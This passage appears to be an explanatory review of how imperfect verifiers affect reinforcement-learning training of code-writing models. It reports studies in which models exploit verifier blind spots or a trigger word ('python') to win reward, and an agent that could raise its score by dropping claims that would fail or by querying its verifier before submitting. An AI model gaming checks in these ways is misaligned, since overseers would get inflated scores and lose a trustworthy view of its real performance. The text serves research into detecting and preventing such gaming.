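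| Batch | Correct | Unnoticed bug | Other bugs | q0 | J | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0 | -0.10 | 92% |
| 12 | 61% | 39% | 0% | 0 | -0.10 | 94% |
| 22 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 0 | -0.10 | 96% |

At first, training helps because it removes the bugs that the verifier can detect. Every incorrect program that remains has the bug the verifier misses, so it always passes, while correct programs still fail a tenth of the time. Further training therefore gradually increases the share of incorrect programs, and the pass rate keeps rising. A probe set built from the first batch would give q0 = 0.70 throughout. To get accurate rates, the scorer would have to label programs from the current batch.

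If the verifier instead missed 30% of bugs at random, every incorrect program would pass with probability 0.3. This is below the average pass rate, so training would steadily remove them all.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing a trigger, the word "python". Training with this verifier reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

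A blind spot causes this decline only if the model produces the faulty programs often enough for training to reinforce them. In another study in the survey, weak tests inflated a model's training reward by about 8 points, but its accuracy on other problems was unaffected, and wrong programs that passed didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

### A stress test of an agent's own verifier

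A system may show no visible gaming only because nothing pushed it to find a weakness. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested this with an agent that designs machine-learning models and explains its choices. The verifier plays a similar role to one that grades code, though the task is different. If the agent claims that a piece of input data is important, the verifier removes that data, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy drops. The score is roughly the average drop over all claims, so the agent can raise it by leaving out claims that would fail.

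The researchers divided the verifier's average contribution to the agent's objective by the normal variation in accuracy between designs. In their original system, this ratio was at most 0.089, so the verifier barely affected the search. They then raised the verifier's weight until the ratio reached 64 on one task, but the agent still didn't make fewer claims.

The search didn't find a way to game the score, but that doesn't show that the verifier is robust. When the researchers explained the scoring and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks, so it was capable of gaming the score. The search had at most 38 attempts, and its feedback didn't include the number of claims.

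In a separate test, the agent could query the verifier up to four times before committing to each design. On four of the six tasks, it then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, although most of these changes were within the normal variation between runs. On one credit-scoring task, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while a score on data the agent had not used fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The score fell similarly on two other tasks, but with wide uncertainty. A special scoring rule for small models may explain part of the fall on two of these three tasks. Lee and colleagues used one language model and three runs per setting, and call the evidence preliminary.

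Developers of coding agents face the same choice, since an agent that can run the verifier before submitting can revise its program until it passes. They could count how often the verifier changed which program the agent submitted to see whether the verdicts had any influence. They need labels that the agent has never been able to query to tell whether that influence was good.

### Training on noisy verdicts

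Two 2026 studies of training code-writing models seem to disagree about how good a verifier has to be. *Rate or Fate?* concludes that the sign of J decides whether training succeeds. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that moderate random noise did little harm.

Both used a method that generates several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If p is the share of incorrect answers, *Rate or Fate?* shows that, in the simplest case, training changes it at the rate:

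-η × J × p²(1 - p)² / σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so errors become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below. In theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but a smaller J takes longer to reach it.

The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They used test results as the correct verdicts and changed some at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

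| False passes | False fails | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | -0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of J, but a lower J also led to a lower score after the same 1,410 training steps. The experiment was too short to show whether the scores would eventually meet. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false passes do more harm than false fails.

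Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and measured the average share of tests that its programs passed on 90 others. Training with correct results raised this share from 0.487 to 0.890. In further runs, each time a problem came up, the researchers reversed the results for all its answers with a fixed probability. At probabilities of up to 20%, the average score was within one percentage point of 0.890, and at 30% it was two points lower. At 40% it fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

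These results are compatible with the rule about J, since reversing 20% of results gives a J of 1 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.6, and reversing 40% still gives 0.2. Both studies found that training can work with a fairly inaccurate verifier, and they differ mainly in how much the noise lowered the trained model's accuracy.

The two studies used different models, problems and types of noise. *Rate or Fate?* changed the verdict on each answer separately, which can rank a wrong answer above a right one in the same group. Plesner and colleagues also reversed whole groups, which leaves each group's comparisons either all intact or all reversed. The comparisons then still favor right answers on average if fewer than 50% of groups are reversed. When they reversed 10% of results for individual answers instead, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Only two runs used individual reversals.

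J doesn't fully predict how training will go. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which training Llama-3.1-8B failed completely when 30% of rewards were reversed. That reversal gives a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed training down.

Neither study tested persistent blind spots. With random noise, the same bug may pass one check and fail the next, so the model can't learn which bugs the verifier misses. Plesner and colleagues say their random-noise experiments don't model persistent blind spots. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* allows J to change during training, but the experiments kept the error rates fixed. In the simplified example above, J starts at 0.6 and becomes negative after one round, so anyone who measured J before training would have wrongly predicted success.

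Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with two language models as verifiers. Each read the program and predicted which tests it would pass.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the larger verifier, the model learned nearly as much as it did from the real tests. With the smaller one, the model's score peaked early and then fell, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. The simplified example has the same pattern, but the researchers didn't identify a weakness that the model had exploited. They did only one training run with each verifier and measured its error rates only on programs written by the model it was training, so they couldn't tell which errors caused the difference. Both verifiers passed more than 90% of correct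 work, so a high q1 isn't enough.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Occasional trusted rewards may not be enough to stop a model from exploiting a blind spot. In the arithmetic experiments, accuracy still collapsed in the worst cases with a correct verifier on every tenth training step. Preventing the collapse required a correct verifier on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.
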